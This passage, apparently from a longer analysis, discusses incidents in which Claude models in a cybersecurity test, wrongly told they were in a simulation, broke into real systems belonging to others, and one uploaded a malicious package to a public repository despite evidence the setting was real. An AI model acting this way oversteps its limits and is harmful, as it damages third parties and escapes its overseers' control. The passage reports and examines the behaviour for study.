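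Anthropic was testing the cybersecurity skills of its Claude models by asking them to break into computer systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems that belonged to others. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but they discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and said the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, so it did not treat the misconfiguration as a complete excuse, even though its own test setup had made the statement false. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

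The statement about the simulation was an ambient assumption that described the setting rather than the task and determined which actions were acceptable. Attacking a system was the exercise if the statement was true, but a break-in if it was false. An assumption like that needs more checking than the web shop's line about cents, because editing the code afterwards cannot always undo a mistake.

The models behaved much like Claude Code in Xu and Wu's study, which noticed that the code contradicted its instructions and followed the instructions anyway. The cases also fit the lost interception reading, since Anthropic's judgement implies that a more careful agent would have stopped. But these cases, too, included no people to compare the models with. Blocking outside connections would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models believed.

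Unlike the company accounts, these cases came to light because the models had affected real systems. If a model in another test had noticed that something was wrong and stopped, there would have been no break-in to investigate. The four incidents therefore show that a false statement about the setting can lead a capable model to do real damage, but not how often a model that receives such a statement will act on it.
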